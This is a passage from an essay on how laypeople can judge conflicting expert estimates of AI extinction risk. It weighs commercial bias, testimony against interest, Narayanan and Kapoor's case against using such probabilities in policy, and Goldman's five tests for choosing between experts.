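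The survey is strong evidence that companies didn't invent the worry. It doesn't show that outsiders are as worried as Hubinger, because his figure covers only extinction within ten years. Alexander's point about timing is also strong. Sam Altman, for example, wrote in February 2015, before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Also, not everyone selling AI uses this pitch. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have both dismissed such fears.

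These objections don't rule out one version of the theory, because it doesn't require anyone to lie. Investors may prefer founders who believe they are building the most powerful technology in history, and people who believe that are also more likely to think it could be catastrophic. The warnings would then be sincere, but the public would hear more of them because the people who believe them attract more money.

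Even readers who accept the theory shouldn't conclude that the risk is small. In the formula for deference, distrusting a developer lowers the weight *w* but leaves *r*, the reader's own estimate, unchanged. A reader who already put the risk at 5% has no reason to move to zero just because an AI company benefits when people believe it is 10%.

### Treating a high estimate as a minimum

A reader could also treat the 10% estimate as a minimum. This argument combines the medical finding that practitioners often understate the harms of what they provide with the claim that testimony against interest is usually sincere. American courts admit some statements of this kind that they would otherwise exclude as hearsay.

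Hubinger's reply to Coxon looks like a statement against his own interest. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he admitted Anthropic had no plan yet, as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The argument is that if even he puts the risk above 10%, the real figure must be higher.

The two parts of this argument undermine each other. The medical surveys cover ordinary practitioners, who may have the usual reasons to play down harm. Someone who publicly says there is a 10% chance that their industry will kill everyone has evidently not given in to those reasons. A reader counts the bias twice by trusting Hubinger because he resisted it and then raising his number to correct for it.

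Testimony against interest is also stronger evidence that a speaker is sincere than that the speaker is right. The hospice doctors in Chicago were sincere, but their forecasts were far too optimistic.

Hubinger may not have spoken against his own interest. The lack of a plan is embarrassing for Anthropic, but a large danger makes the alignment team he leads more important. An estimate would be more striking if it ran against the interest of the person giving it, such as a high one from the company's head of sales or a low one from a safety researcher.

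Selection causes a further problem. In the invented example, the speakers' estimate of 10.5% was about five times their typical colleague's estimate, so treating it as a minimum would have made the error worse.

### Giving the numbers no weight in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore estimates of the probability of extinction from AI, whoever provides them. They reason that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that nobody can justify a particular estimate.

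Forecasters have to rely on judgment to estimate the risk of extinction by AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". Nothing similar enough has ever happened for forecasters to count past cases, as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers. Nobody has a theory of AI comparable to the physics that astronomers combine with the frequency of small asteroid impacts to estimate the risk of a huge one.

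Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody can measure skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, but the other never gives a figure below 1%, and so could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet they calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be reasonably sure that the first forecaster would have the better Brier score.

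That number is so large partly because their two forecasters answer different questions, and luck can then outweigh the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough on the same assumptions, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Researchers could run a test of that size, although someone who is good at forecasting other rare events might still be bad at forecasting extinction.

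Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. Besides selection, they note that among AI safety researchers, a high figure can signal commitment to the cause. They also mention a scoring rule that penalizes a forecaster infinitely for giving 0% to something that then happens, which encourages anyone unsure about a small risk to round up.

They don't object to people making such forecasts for research or private decisions. They want governments to choose policies that help across a range of possible risks, even if the risk turns out to be negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

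A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and governments should also ask which policies would help if the risk were high. This is a serious objection, because a decision not to restrict AI also depends on a guess about how dangerous it is. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom, which is a defensible political principle but not evidence about the size of the risk.

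Another reader supported their conclusion for a different reason. An astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody tries to prevent it. AI risk has no such baseline, because companies work to make their systems controllable as part of making a useful product. Developers rarely explain what precautions their estimates assume, so two people who both say 10% may be estimating different things.

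Later evidence has weakened the claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that anyone who does use the tournament's numbers should prefer those of the forecasting specialists to those of the AI experts. By mid-2025 the two groups had proved about equally accurate overall, and the AI experts had given higher probabilities to the advances in AI that happened.

If governments follow the essay's advice, they must also ignore low estimates given without justification. An executive who puts the risk of extinction at 0.01% has no more past cases to base this on than Hubinger does.

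### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

A layperson can't redo the experts' work, but Goldman thinks five kinds of evidence can help them choose between two experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, the opinions of other experts, credentials, interests and track records. Hubinger, who puts the risk of extinction above 10%, and LeCun, who has "zero concerns" about it, are a good test case.

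A layperson who can't tell whether a technical claim is true may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other ignores them. Goldman treats answering objections as a modest sign of greater expertise. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that a well-prepared debater will look better than a real expert who debates badly. People who have devoted their careers to AI risk will also have answers ready that a skeptic who finds the subject silly never bothered to prepare. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* rejects homeopathy but concedes that its defender would probably sound more knowledgeable than the paper's author in a public debate.

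Goldman also works out when a second expert's agreement counts as evidence. Suppose a colleague of Hubinger's would agree with him 80% of the time whether he was right or wrong. Goldman proves that such a colleague's agreement adds nothing. If *H* is the claim that the risk is above 10%, agreement counts as extra evidence only when

P(colleague believes *H*, given that Hubinger does and *H* is true) > P(colleague believes *H*, given that Hubinger does and *H* is false).

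If a colleague had an 80% chance of agreeing with Hubinger if Hubinger were right and a 40% chance if Hubinger were wrong, the colleague's agreement would double the odds that Hubinger was right. For the colleagues who posted under Coxon's thread, the two probabilities were probably closer to equal, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. Levy objects that outsiders can't judge this well, because scientists constantly and properly rely on one another's work, and it takes knowledge of the field to tell healthy reliance from groupthink.

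Credentials don't distinguish the two sides. Hinton, who thinks a 10% risk of extinction is not unreasonable, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The award recognized their work on neural networks, which doesn't prove they are good at predicting what neural networks will do to humanity.

Interests are easier for a layperson to investigate, but both men have them. Hubinger works for Anthropic, and LeCun runs an AI company. Goldman adds that a whole field may share a bias, such as a tendency to exaggerate its findings to attract funding. A layperson would find this very hard to detect, because the other experts they might consult would share it. AI safety researchers could share a tendency to overstate danger, and commercial AI researchers could share a tendency to understate it.

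Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence about which experts to believe. Few people can predict whether an eclipse will be visible in Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there that day can check whether the astronomers were right. Predictions about AI capabilities can eventually be checked in the same way, but a prediction of extinction can't. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on other questions also had no clear relationship with their estimates of existential risk. Track records can therefore help a layperson decide whom to believe about next year's models, but not yet about extinction.

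Levy concludes that laypeople can use such tests only to extend trust they already have. A reader who trusts LeCun will see Anthropic's staff as an echo chamber, while one who trusts Hubinger will see hundreds of separate judgments, so Goldman's test of agreement will confirm what each already thought. Levy is probably too pessimistic about interests and track records, because readers who otherwise disagree can still agree that someone owns shares or that a prediction failed to come true by its stated date.
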